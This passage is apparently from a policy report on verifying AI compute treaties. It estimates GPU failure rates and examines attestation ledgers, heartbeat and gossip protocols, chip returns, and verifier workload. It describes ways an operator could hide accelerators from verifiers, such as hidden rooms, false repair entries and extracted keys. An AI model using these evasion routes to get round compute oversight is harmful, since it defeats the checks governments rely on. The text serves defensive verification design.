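Some errors affect more than one of these measures. A false entry on the list raises the power that the verifier expects, which can hide the power drawn by an undeclared accelerator. The power bound on the total still holds, but more accelerators could be working without attestation than the verifier would infer from the meter. The manufacturer is another common source of error, since it issues the certificates and probably also supplies the serial numbers and sales records. If it secretly delivered extra chips, they would be missing from the records and from any check that relied on its list of serial numbers.

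A hidden room with its own electricity and network connections would cause the most trouble, because it could evade the power meter, the tray sample, the port lists and the gateway at once. If three checks each had a 10 percent chance of missing such a room, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the operator has found a way around all three, the chance of missing the room is at least 5 percent, however good each check is.

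More meters inside the known halls wouldn't reduce that risk much, so the verifier needs evidence that fails for different reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. But a technician who has worked in the hidden room can report it even if every certificate is valid and every meter reading looks normal.

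## Handling failed, replaced and silent chips

Even an honest operator will almost never get an answer from every accelerator on its membership list, because some chips in a large cluster are always broken, restarting or waiting for repair. The verifier has to tolerate ordinary failures without giving the operator an easy way to hide working chips.

### How often chips fail

Several later studies use Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 as their reference. *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned, over 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Of the 419 unexpected interruptions, GPU faults (including NVLink) caused 148 and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 72. Only two CPUs failed. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, cite one hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that rate matches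 the run's figures only if planned maintenance is included. Unexpected interruptions came about every 3.1 hours.

Larger clusters have more frequent failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar figure for network links alone, assuming that each link between a network card and a switch lasts five years on average. The example cluster has 18,432 such links, so under the same assumption one would fail every 2.4 hours.

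Failures are also uneven. *AIReSim* (2026) separates random failures from systematic ones and cites earlier research in which a small proportion of servers caused most of the systematic failures. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 A100s whose failure rate varied sevenfold. It also predicts that GPUs in large NVLink groups will fail more often than those in eight-GPU servers, partly because they have more memory and more cables.

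### Most failures don't cost a chip

Training jobs are often interrupted for reasons other than a broken accelerator. Wan and colleagues classified the incidents in 778,135 ByteDance jobs over three months. CUDA errors, which come from NVIDIA's GPU software, made up 36.1 percent, and deliberate restarts to change code or data made up 17.3 percent. InfiniBand errors accounted for 2.9 percent, and GPU memory errors and unavailable GPUs together accounted for 0.5 percent. Errors that look like hardware faults may also have other causes. In the largest jobs, the users' own code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses.

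Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted both errors and replacements on Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois:

| Component | 448 A100s, 895 days | 608 H100s, 146 days |
|---|---|---|
| Memory management unit | 8,863 errors | 1,737 errors |
| GPU system processor | 3,857 errors | 3 errors |
| NVLink | 1,922 errors | None |
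| Memory (uncorrectable errors) | 34 errors | 24 errors |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |

Delta's staff replaced one A100 for about every 3,700 critical errors, and one H100 for every 900. Temporary absences were much more common. On average, servers with A100s were available 99.4 percent of the time, and servers with H100s 99.3 percent. Recovery took 19 hours after one memory error and two minutes after another.

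Operators also take working chips out of service. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that excluded servers include some with confirmed faults, some that are only slow, and some removed as a precaution. ByteDance removes whole groups of suspect machines because searching for the faulty one would leave thousands of GPUs idle. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose operator excludes machines that have failed before, even after repair, because they are more likely to fail again.

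### Why all-or-nothing attestation fails

SEDA and SANA need every device to stay connected throughout a round. If a verifier accepted only complete rounds from a large cluster, it would reject almost all of them. Suppose each accelerator in the example cluster is reachable 99.9 percent of the time. On average, 18,432 × 0.001 = 18.4 accelerators will be missing from a round. If the absences are independent, the probability that nobody is missing is:

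0.999^18,432 ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁹

That is about once in 100 million rounds. At one round per hour, the operator would wait more than 11,000 years for a complete result.

Accelerators in the same server often disappear together, which makes complete rounds slightly more likely. If only whole servers dropped out, and each was reachable 99.9 percent of the time, all 4,608 servers would answer in about 1 percent of rounds. But Cui and colleagues measured only 99.3 percent for H100 servers. At that rate, 129 accelerators would be missing on average, and a complete round would practically never happen.

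An estimate based on repair times is similar. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* attributes 78 percent of the Llama 3 failures to hardware and assumes that each takes three to five days to fix, which it says may be too low. At the Llama 3 rate, the example cluster would have 6.8 hardware failures per day, so 20 to 34 accelerators would be awaiting repair at any time. If each failure took a whole four-GPU server out of service, the number would be 82 to 136.

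### Naming the missing and setting a minimum

An incomplete round is still useful if the report lists the silent devices, which an aggregate signature with a list of exceptions makes possible. If 18 of 18,432 devices are silent, the verifier has evidence for the rest but can't determine what firmware those 18 run, where they are or whether they work. It can still check whether the same devices are silent in repeated rounds, and ask an inspector to find them.

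The verifier also needs to decide how many absences are too many. A minimum share sets that limit, and the right value depends on how reliable the cluster is. The limits below would reject an honest operator about once in 10,000 rounds:

| Assumption | Missing on average | Most that may be missing | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single accelerators, 99.9% available | 18 | 36 | 99.8% |
| Whole servers, 99.3% available | 129 | 220 | 98.8% |

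A limit of 220 accelerators is equivalent to three racks. On an average day, the operator could withdraw about 90 working accelerators and still pass. A stricter limit would let the operator withdraw fewer but reject more honest rounds. The operator also has an incentive to exaggerate how unreliable its hardware is. The limit should therefore be based on the cluster's own record over several months, with inspectors checking some of the reported failures.

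### Repeating the round

Some silent accelerators will be back an hour later, so the verifier can hold another round and combine the answers. If absences lasted only moments, two rounds would nearly always be enough. At 99.9 percent availability, a given accelerator would have a one-in-a-million chance of missing both rounds, and the chance that all 18,432 had answered at least once would be 98 percent.

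Outages last too long for a quick retry to help much. *MCCL* cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion, and recovery on Delta sometimes took most of a day. The operator should therefore get further attempts over a day or more, and each round should have a short deadline, since waiting a few more minutes would bring in few extra answers.

The combined result no longer describes the cluster at a single moment. If a technician replaced a chip at noon, the old and new chips might both have answered that day, and the verifier would count 18,433. A chip could also answer in this cluster in the morning and work in another in the afternoon. If one answer per calendar day is enough, the operator could have a chip answer early on Monday and late on Tuesday, and use it elsewhere for almost two days in between.

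### A ledger of changes

To avoid counting replacements twice, the verifier needs a history of the membership list. The operator could keep a signed ledger in which every accelerator has a status, such as active, spare, awaiting repair, returned or destroyed. It would work like this:

1. The operator signs an entry for each change, with the accelerator's key, the time and its position in the building. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so the operator can't change an old entry without changing all the later hashes.
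2. Before each round, the operator sends the verifier the latest hash. This fixes which accelerators should answer.
3. The verifier sends its nonce and compares the answers with the ledger. It flags any active accelerator that is silent and any supposedly broken one that answers.
4. The operator has a limited time, perhaps 24 hours, to explain each discrepancy in a new entry.

Replacing one chip would produce three entries:

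| Accelerator | Change | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Active to awaiting repair | Only the operator |
| B | Spare to active | B, by signing a new nonce |
| A | Awaiting repair to returned | The manufacturer |

The ledger also has to account for the 268 accelerators that are in the example cluster's sales records but not on its membership list. It might list 200 as spares, 34 as awaiting repair and 34 as returned to the manufacturer. Spares need checks too. ByteDance keeps standby machines that test themselves before they join a job, and machines like these could answer in every round. Inspectors would have to rely on seals and visits for spares still in their boxes.

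*Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (2025) applies a similar idea to cloud services, recording each service's history of policies, attestations and certificates so that others can audit it. Such a ledger is trustworthy only if everybody gets the same version. In *Think Global, Act Local* (2020), Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues note that most designs rely on users comparing the versions they receive, but few protocols for this are ready for use. They propose one in which users do their own auditing instead of trusting a fixed group of auditors. Under a treaty, two inspectorates could compare the latest hash after every round, and a difference would show that the operator was keeping two ledgers.

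The ledger's main benefit is that the operator can't change an explanation after recording it. It doesn't prove that the explanation is true, because the operator can write "awaiting repair" next to a working chip, and the hash will protect that false entry just as it protects true ones.

### Heartbeats

Researchers have designed several attestation schemes for networks where devices often go missing. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, in *DARPA*, treat an absence as possible evidence of tampering. They reason that anyone who wants to open a device and extract its keys has to switch it off or take it away, typically for between several hours and several weeks. The protocol works as follows:

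1. At regular intervals, each device broadcasts a signed message with the current time, called a heartbeat.
2. Its neighbors check the message, record it and pass it on, until every device has a record of every other.
3. At the next attestation, the verifier collects the records and looks for missing heartbeats.

The longest absence that can escape notice is:

t_hb + 2δ + t_x

Here t_hb is the interval between heartbeats, δ is the largest difference between two devices' clocks, and t_x is the longest network delay. If t_hb is ten minutes and δ and t_x are one second each, nobody could remove a device for more than 10 minutes and 3 seconds without leaving a gap. That is short enough if tampering takes hours. Software must not be able to change the clocks, or malware could turn them back and accept a late heartbeat.

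In a simulation of 1,000 devices with slow radio links, a round of heartbeats took about 13 seconds. If each accelerator in the example cluster checked every other's signature, a round would need 340 million checks. Sending the heartbeats straight to the verifier would be much easier, because it would have only 18,432 to check. This would also remove the need for DARPA's assumption that at least one device stays outside the attacker's control, which is hard to justify when the operator owns all of them.

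Ibrahim and colleagues accept that ordinary failures will cause false alarms. In the example cluster these would happen every day, because a repair that takes days is long enough for tampering. Heartbeats would be more useful for deciding which accelerators need an inspection before they count again. They would not reveal attacks on a running chip, such as measuring its power use to work out a key, and the protocol excludes such attacks.

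### Consensus and gossip

*PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) presents a protocol for moving devices such as drones, which may be out of range during a round. Each device checks its own software at a time set by a protected clock. It then keeps two bits for every device in the network: 10 for healthy, 00 for compromised and 11 for unknown. At first it marks every device but itself as unknown. Whenever it receives a neighbor's list, it combines that list with its own using a bitwise AND, which keeps a 1 only where both lists have a 1.

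Suppose a network has three devices. The first device's list is 10 11 11, and it receives 11 00 11 from the second. It combines the two into 10 00 11, which marks the second device as compromised and the third as still unknown. After enough exchanges, the verifier can ask any healthy device for the whole list.

In simulations with about 8,200 moving devices, 95 percent of the devices had information on 95 percent of the reachable devices in less than 70 seconds. For the example cluster, the list would take only 4.6 KB. But 5 percent of the cluster is 920 accelerators, far more than would actually be missing, so the verifier would have to wait longer for a usable count.

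PADS also uses one shared key in its basic version. An operator who extracted it could change any missing chip from unknown to healthy, because unknown (11) AND healthy (10) gives healthy (10). The unknown state is still worth copying. A silent device might be honest, so Ambrosin and colleagues think it is wrong in principle to call it compromised, though they allow a cautious verifier to treat it that way.

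*Careful Whisper* (Kocaoğullar, Petri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for devices to establish trust in others that are offline. When two devices meet, they attest each other if they haven't already, then exchange lists of the devices they trust. If A trusts B and B has checked C, A can trust C without contacting it. Checking every pair directly in the example cluster would take 340 million attestations, while this method would take about 37,000 in the ideal case.

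In simulated networks of up to 200 devices, trust continued to spread when only 75, 50 or even 25 percent of attestations succeeded, although more slowly. In some sparse networks it leveled off just below 90 percent. Attestations can fail because of lost messages, restarts, outdated drivers, mismatched certificates or unavailable attestation servers, so a silent chip may be working perfectly.

Each entry in a device's list can have an expiry date, after which the device needs a new attestation. For a regulator, this date sets the maximum age of the evidence. If entries last a day, a chip that left the cluster this morning can still count as present tonight. In the basic version, a device whose owner has broken its hardware protection can also report unchecked devices as trustworthy. An extension for networks with controlled membership counters this with signatures from the devices themselves.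 A central authority issues signing keys that expire and can refuse new keys to devices on a blocklist.

A GPU cluster doesn't need neighbors to vouch for each other, but refusing new keys could still be useful because it would stop an accelerator that the operator had written off from quietly rejoining the count later. The accelerator could still compute, though, and these schemes wouldn't detect that.

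### Broken or withdrawn

A dead accelerator and one that the operator has moved to a secret site look the same to the verifier, because neither responds. If the operator fills the empty position with a spare, the cluster still produces 18,432 valid signatures, draws its usual power and has all its links.

A chip can also be too unreliable for a large training run and still be useful. A fault that stops a job on thousands of GPUs may matter much less in a small job, and an accelerator with a broken NVLink connection may still work by itself. The operator could simply keep the chips that it had good reason to remove, without inventing a fault.

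These estimates show how many accelerators might go through the "broken" category in the example cluster each year:

| Basis | Annual rate | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| A100s replaced on Delta | 0.36% | 67 |
| H100s replaced on Delta | 0.82% | 152 |
| GPU and memory faults in the Llama 3 run | 9.1% | 1,670 |

The last row is closer to an upper limit on permanent losses, because it counts every interruption as the permanent loss of a different chip. The number of temporary removals could be higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent per month. If that is a share of servers, the example cluster would have 1,100 to 2,800 server failures a year, some of them on servers that had already failed that year.

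About 150 broken chips a year seems a reasonable working figure, but it is based on only two replaced H100s, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 18 to 550. Delta's H100s were also busy only 41 percent of the time, so a cluster that trains around the clock might lose more. A verifier therefore couldn't accuse an operator of cheating just because it reported 300 broken chips instead of 150.

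Each Vera Rubin board holds two GPUs, so if technicians replaced the whole board whenever one GPU failed, they would also remove up to 150 working GPUs a year.

The 152 Rubin GPUs are less than 1 percent of the cluster, but if they worked, they could perform 10^24 operations in about nine days at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above that level. Over five years, 760 chips would pass through the category, enough to fill more than ten racks.

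### Returns and witnessed destruction

The verifier can close most of this gap by refusing to write off a chip until someone other than the operator confirms what happened to it. The operator could have 30 days to return each broken chip to the manufacturer or destroy it in front of an inspector. The manufacturer or inspector would identify the chip and sign its final entry in the ledger, and the manufacturer would revoke the chip's certificate.

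At 152 chips a year, this would mean about three a week, with 12 or 13 waiting at any time. The number of unexplained chips would stay near that level instead of growing every year. Returns should also be fairly easy to arrange, because many of IBM's failures already needed repair by the vendor. If the manufacturer repaired and resold a chip, a new entry would have to record its next owner.

A dead chip is hard to identify because it can't sign a challenge. The operator might keep a working accelerator and hand over a dead one from elsewhere with a false label. The manufacturer may be able to read an identifier from a chip that no longer starts. Otherwise, inspectors would need to have recorded physical details that are hard to copy when the chip arrived. Whether to return the chip to the manufacturer or destroy it also depends on whom the verifier trusts. A government that worries the operator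 and manufacturer might work together would probably prefer destruction, with its own inspector present.

### Replacing chips in sealed groups

Replacing a chip is harder if the accelerators belong to a fixed set, in which only the original members can form fast links with each other. A replacement looks just like the unauthorized additions that the set is meant to exclude. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips in large clusters fail often enough that any such system has to allow swaps. They leave open whether there is a secure way to change a set's membership.

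If every rack in the example cluster were a fixed set and 152 accelerators failed at random each year, about 115 of the 256 racks would lose at least one in the first year. After five years, about 13 would still be complete. A single loss can affect the whole rack, because some training methods split each step of the calculation among all the GPUs in an NVLink group. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* finds that larger groups lose more of their usable capacity for the same number of failed GPUs.

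Replacing entire racks would remove about 8,300 accelerators in the first year to get rid of 152 broken ones. The manufacturer could instead build spares into each set, so that a rack of 72 ran jobs on 68 and kept four in reserve. The operator would then pay for chips that were usually idle, and the verifier would have to count them as available for training.

One-for-one swaps would waste less hardware. The set would accept a new chip's key only if both the regulator and the manufacturer had signed it. It would permanently reject the old key in the same step, so it would never have more than 72 members. But anyone who could forge those signatures could replace the set's members at will. Someone would also still have to witness the rejected chip's return or destruction.

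## Estimating the verifier's workload

If the verifier held a round every hour, the example cluster would send it about 442,000 accelerator reports a day. One processor core could check them all in half an hour. Finding out why some accelerators failed or sent no report would take much longer, because people would have to do some of the work.

### What one report costs

A sample result that Intel (2026) publishes for its attestation service lists more than 20 checks on each NVIDIA GPU. Most of them belong to the first three tasks in this table:

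| Task | Cost per report | What the verifier can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Check the signature and certificates | About 4 milliseconds | Certificates it has already checked |
| Look up revocations | An online query or a search of a local list | Recent answers |
| Compare firmware with approved values | Microseconds | Approved values for each version |
| Store the evidence | About 10 KB | Certificates it has already stored |
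| Follow up an exception | Minutes to days of someone's time | The explanation, if other devices have the same fault |

The 4 milliseconds cover checking five signatures, one on the report and four on the certificates. The estimate allows 0.8 milliseconds for each, which is probably too high because it is ten times the figure Boneh and colleagues give for a weaker version of ECDSA. Comparing the firmware takes little computation because an H100 reports only 64 measurements. The approved values come in two signed files, one for the driver and one for the GPU's boot firmware, and all GPUs with the same versions share them.

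Revocation lookups can be the slowest automated task because they depend on someone else's server. The verifier can't skip them, because the GPU certificates in Intel's sample don't expire until the year 9999, so revocation is the only practical way to retire a stolen key.

NVIDIA runs the service that answers these queries, as well as the services that supply approved values and verify evidence. Intel warns that a delay at NVIDIA's verification service may outlast the validity of the verifier's nonce, and that NVIDIA may throttle requests without an API key. Intel's local verifier avoids the live call to the verification service but still needs approved values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A fault at NVIDIA could therefore produce thousands of exceptions even when every GPU is working.

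### How many reports there would be

| With hourly rounds | Example cluster | One million accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per day | 442,368 | 24 million |
| Average reports per second | 5.1 | 278 |
| Requests per round, eight GPUs each | 2,304 | 125,000 |
| Processor time per day, one core | 29 minutes | 26 hours |
| Storage per year | 1.6 TB | 88 TB |

The reports in a round arrive almost together, but the verifier can save them and check them afterwards. One core would need 73 seconds to check the reports from the example cluster. It would need 66 minutes for a million accelerators, so two cores could finish before the next round. Storing a year of evidence from a million accelerators would cost about €1,600, based on the hard-drive price of about €18 per terabyte implied by the proposal for fingerprinting a data center's traffic.

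Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request. If each four-GPU server in the example cluster sent its own request, a round would take 4,608 requests. Intel's list of supported GPUs also stops at Blackwell, so Intel would have to add Rubin first.

Each request returns one overall result, which is negative if any of its GPUs fails. In Intel's example of a mixed result, one GPU passes and the other has the wrong driver and boot firmware versions. If 1 percent of the example cluster's accelerators had this problem at random, about 178 of the 2,304 requests would fail. The verifier would need the result for each GPU to avoid suspecting more than 1,200 healthy GPUs in the failed requests.

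### How large clouds check their servers

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a check that takes place just before a machine receives work:

1. Google's management software keeps a record of the parts in each machine and updates it after repairs. It uses this record to write a signed policy, which lists the identity, firmware and expected measurements of each security chip in the machine.
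2. The job scheduler fetches the policy from the machine itself and checks it against a local copy of the revocation list.
3. The scheduler sends nonces to the security chips. A component such as the management controller passes on their signed answers.
4. If the answers match the policy, the machine receives short-lived credentials that it needs for its work.

The policy and the revocation list are already in place, so the check doesn't depend on any other service working at that moment. A regulator could also keep a local revocation list if it set a maximum age for the list.

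Google's second check needs no challenge. Google encrypts each machine's credentials so that the machine's security chip will decrypt them only if the machine has started approved software (Google, 2024). A machine with the wrong software can't join its cluster until automated repair has fixed it. When Google patches a serious flaw, it issues new credentials that work only with the patched version and revokes the old ones.

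Microsoft runs a separate attestation service in each Azure cluster, according to its *Measured boot and host attestation*. Thousands of Azure hosts go through maintenance every day, and Microsoft verifies each one before it rejoins the fleet. Some customers' virtual machines also send boot measurements to Microsoft periodically after they start.

Google says most attestation failures come from bugs in software rollouts, so it automatically reinstalls the machine's software and stops any rollout that causes a rising number of failures. Microsoft cuts off the failed host and investigates the cause before letting the host return. The two companies' accounts show that frequent attestation is practical, but neither gives a fleet size, failure rate or false-alarm rate, so a regulator can't use them to estimate how many exceptions to expect.

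Cloud providers also run many of their checks in response to events, such as a restart or a new job. An operator who takes an accelerator out of the building wouldn't trigger such a check, so a regulator needs regular or surprise rounds of checks as well.

### Keylime's results

Keylime is open-source software that attests servers through their TPMs. Its creators told AFCEA that a TPM takes about a second per cryptographic operation (*Keylime Provides Root-of-Trust at Scale*). That limits how often a single server can answer, but thousands of servers can sign at the same time. The operator can add verifiers as the fleet grows.

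In early tests with simulated machines, one Keylime verifier collected and checked more than 2,000 answers per second, seven times the rate needed for hourly rounds on a million accelerators. In another test, with a 100-millisecond round trip between the verifier and the machines, it handled 208 per second, or about 750,000 per hour. Distance would therefore be manageable for a verifier in another country.

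Peters and Almasi (2021) report that IBM planned to use Keylime across its entire cloud fleet. IBM would check machines continuously and stop offering customers any that failed.

A tenant checking a cloud provider's servers is more like an outside verifier. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected a forbidden program on a server in under a second and revoked the server's network keys. The tenant's other servers cut their connections to it about three seconds after the violation. But the tenant could cut the server off only because it controlled keys that the server needed. A regulator would have similar power only if the accelerators needed its approval to communicate.

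*PRA-TLS* describes experiments with Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms by making healthy machines fail. The researchers also found five ways for an attacker to avoid detection. Policies that adapt to updates can reduce the false alarms. A regulator could also avoid many of them by not checking the whole operating system, because counting accelerators requires evidence about their keys and firmware, which should change much less often than a server's software.

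### NVIDIA's fleet monitoring

NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence service generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). The service is free for owners and tenants of NVIDIA's data center GPUs, and NVIDIA says it draws on experience with hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud.

The default settings are much less demanding than hourly attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration*, the agent on each machine attests every 24 hours and updates the inventory every hour. Either interval can be as short as five minutes, and the operator can also switch attestation off. Attesting every five minutes, the example cluster would produce 5.3 million reports a day, which one core could still check in under six hours.

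The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* list bugs that a regulator could easily mistake for cheating. One version showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. Another bug stopped the agent from sending a server's initial inventory data, even for its working GPUs, when the driver's management library couldn't detect one GPU. NVIDIA has fixed both, but a treaty inspectorate might have spent days asking why two chips had the same serial number or why a whole server was missing.

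NVIDIA will also sign an inventory report on request. The signature makes the report harder to alter but doesn't show that the inventory is complete. NVIDIA's *Inventory* explains that even the location groups come from the agent on the operator's machine.

Out-of-band attestation, which Nertney and Gilson list among the newer methods, could reduce exceptions. It bypasses the server's main software, so a working accelerator need not appear absent when a driver crashes or an agent is missing. It would also let the verifier tell a software fault from a dead chip without sending anyone to the building.

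### What an outside verifier lacks

A cloud company already has the information and authority that it needs to resolve most failures:

| | Cloud company | Outside verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Keeps its own and updates it after repairs | Starts with the operator's list |
| Approved software | Chooses the versions and plans the updates | Has to review them or rely on someone else's review |
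| A failed machine | Reinstalls the software and tries again | Asks the operator to act |
| Penalty for failure | Gives the machine no work | Depends on the law or treaty |
| Harm from a false pass | Falls on the company and its customers | May benefit the operator |

The Trusted Computing Group points out that cloud companies can check whether a device came through the expected supply chain and is in the right data center. An outside verifier would have to get that information from manufacturers, sales records and inspections.

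Google can easily get a machine working again by automatically reinstalling its software, but this is harder to do in an inspection because it could erase evidence of a violation. The operator should have to save the failed report and a copy of the unapproved software before repairing anything. A regulator can't be sure that the copy is complete, so if the firmware could hide a serious violation, an inspector may need to examine the machine before it is repaired.

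The verifier also needs advance notice of software updates. If the operator installed a new driver before the verifier had approved it, all 18,432 accelerators could fail attestation in the same round. Google can stop its own rollout when this happens. A regulator could require operators to submit new versions several days ahead and update one rack first, with an exception for urgent security fixes. That would reduce thousands of failures to a few dozen, all with the same known cause.

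### Ways to reduce the work

The verifier could limit full checks to what has changed. Each accelerator would still sign a new nonce in every round, but the verifier could reuse the results of its earlier certificate checks and compare a single hash of the measurements with the last accepted hash. This would reduce the example cluster's daily processor time from 29 minutes to about six. The verifier would need to check for revocations separately, because NVIDIA can revoke a certificate without anything changing on the chip.

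Random rounds reduce the number of reports. If the verifier challenged each accelerator without warning, with a probability of 10 percent every hour, the daily total would fall to about 44,000. A rack absent for one hour would escape notice about 0.05 percent of the time, but a single accelerator absent for a whole day would escape notice 8 percent of the time. Random rounds therefore detect large removals quickly but are poorly suited to keeping an exact count.

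A local verifier could do the routine checks inside the data center. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes such a system for confidential cloud computing. For each new workload, a verifier in a confidential virtual machine checks the manufacturer's certificates, the report's signature, the software measurement, the minimum security version and the nonce. It then issues a certificate, which other workloads accept instead of repeating the checks. Anyone who relies on the local verifier can ask for an attestation report on the verifier itself.

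With one local verifier per rack, the outside verifier would receive 256 results per round instead of 18,432. A local verifier could also repeat a failed check before reporting it, which should remove many exceptions caused by restarts or lost messages. But Asad and colleagues assume that whoever houses the machine won't attack its hardware, and cite recent attacks that succeed with physical access. An operator under inspection has that access, so the outside verifier should still collect the original evidence from a few racks of its choice each round.

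Several verifiers could also share their work. Intel's sample result is valid for only five minutes, so they would need to share the original evidence as well as the verdicts. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes keeping attestation records in a tamper-resistant log for later audits. The log also has to record which attestation key belongs to which TPM, so that auditors can tell which records they can no longer trust if someone compromises the service that registers those keys.

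Verifiers would save the most work by sharing software reviews. Trusted Computing Group suggests that a vendor undergo one audit that all customers can rely on, and that vendors publish their software for others to inspect. Rival governments may not accept each other's audits, but they could agree on one set of approved firmware hashes and each check the signatures themselves, since repeating those checks takes almost no work.

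### The cost of following up exceptions

If servers were available 99.3 percent of the time, as on the Delta supercomputer, an average of 129 of the example cluster's accelerators would fail to answer in each round, leaving about 3,100 missing answers a day. These would come from far fewer separate problems. If all the accelerators in a server failed together and the average absence lasted a day, software could group the missing answers into about 32 new cases a day.

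The next table assumes that each case takes a member of staff 15 minutes, and that one case in 100 needs a site visit:

| Work per day | Example cluster | One million accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time, one core | 29 minutes | 26 hours |
| New cases | 32 | 1,750 |
| Staff time at a desk | 8 hours | 440 hours |
| Site visits | One every three days | 17 or 18 |

The 15 minutes and the share of site visits are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even if software resolved 90 percent of the cases for a million accelerators, the rest would take 44 hours of staff time a day, and an hour of staff time costs far more than an hour on one processor core. The table also leaves out false alarms. At a rate of one per 10,000 reports, they would add 44 cases a day for the example cluster, although an immediate retry would settle many of them.

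Most methods for reducing reports would hardly reduce this work. Checking only what has changed saves processor time but leaves the same number of accelerators that fail to report. Random rounds would miss some brief absences but still find most servers that stayed offline for a day. Retrying, grouping failures by cause and announcing updates in advance would help more, because they reduce the number of cases that reach a person.

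Exceptions therefore account for by far the most work. Testing the links would add some computing, mostly for the operator. If every pair of accelerators within a rack took the 1.8-second bandwidth test each hour, the example cluster would lose about 220 GPU-hours a day, an acceptable 0.05 percent of its capacity. A regulator on a tight budget should worry more about whether it can send someone to find the roughly two servers a week that nobody can account for remotely.
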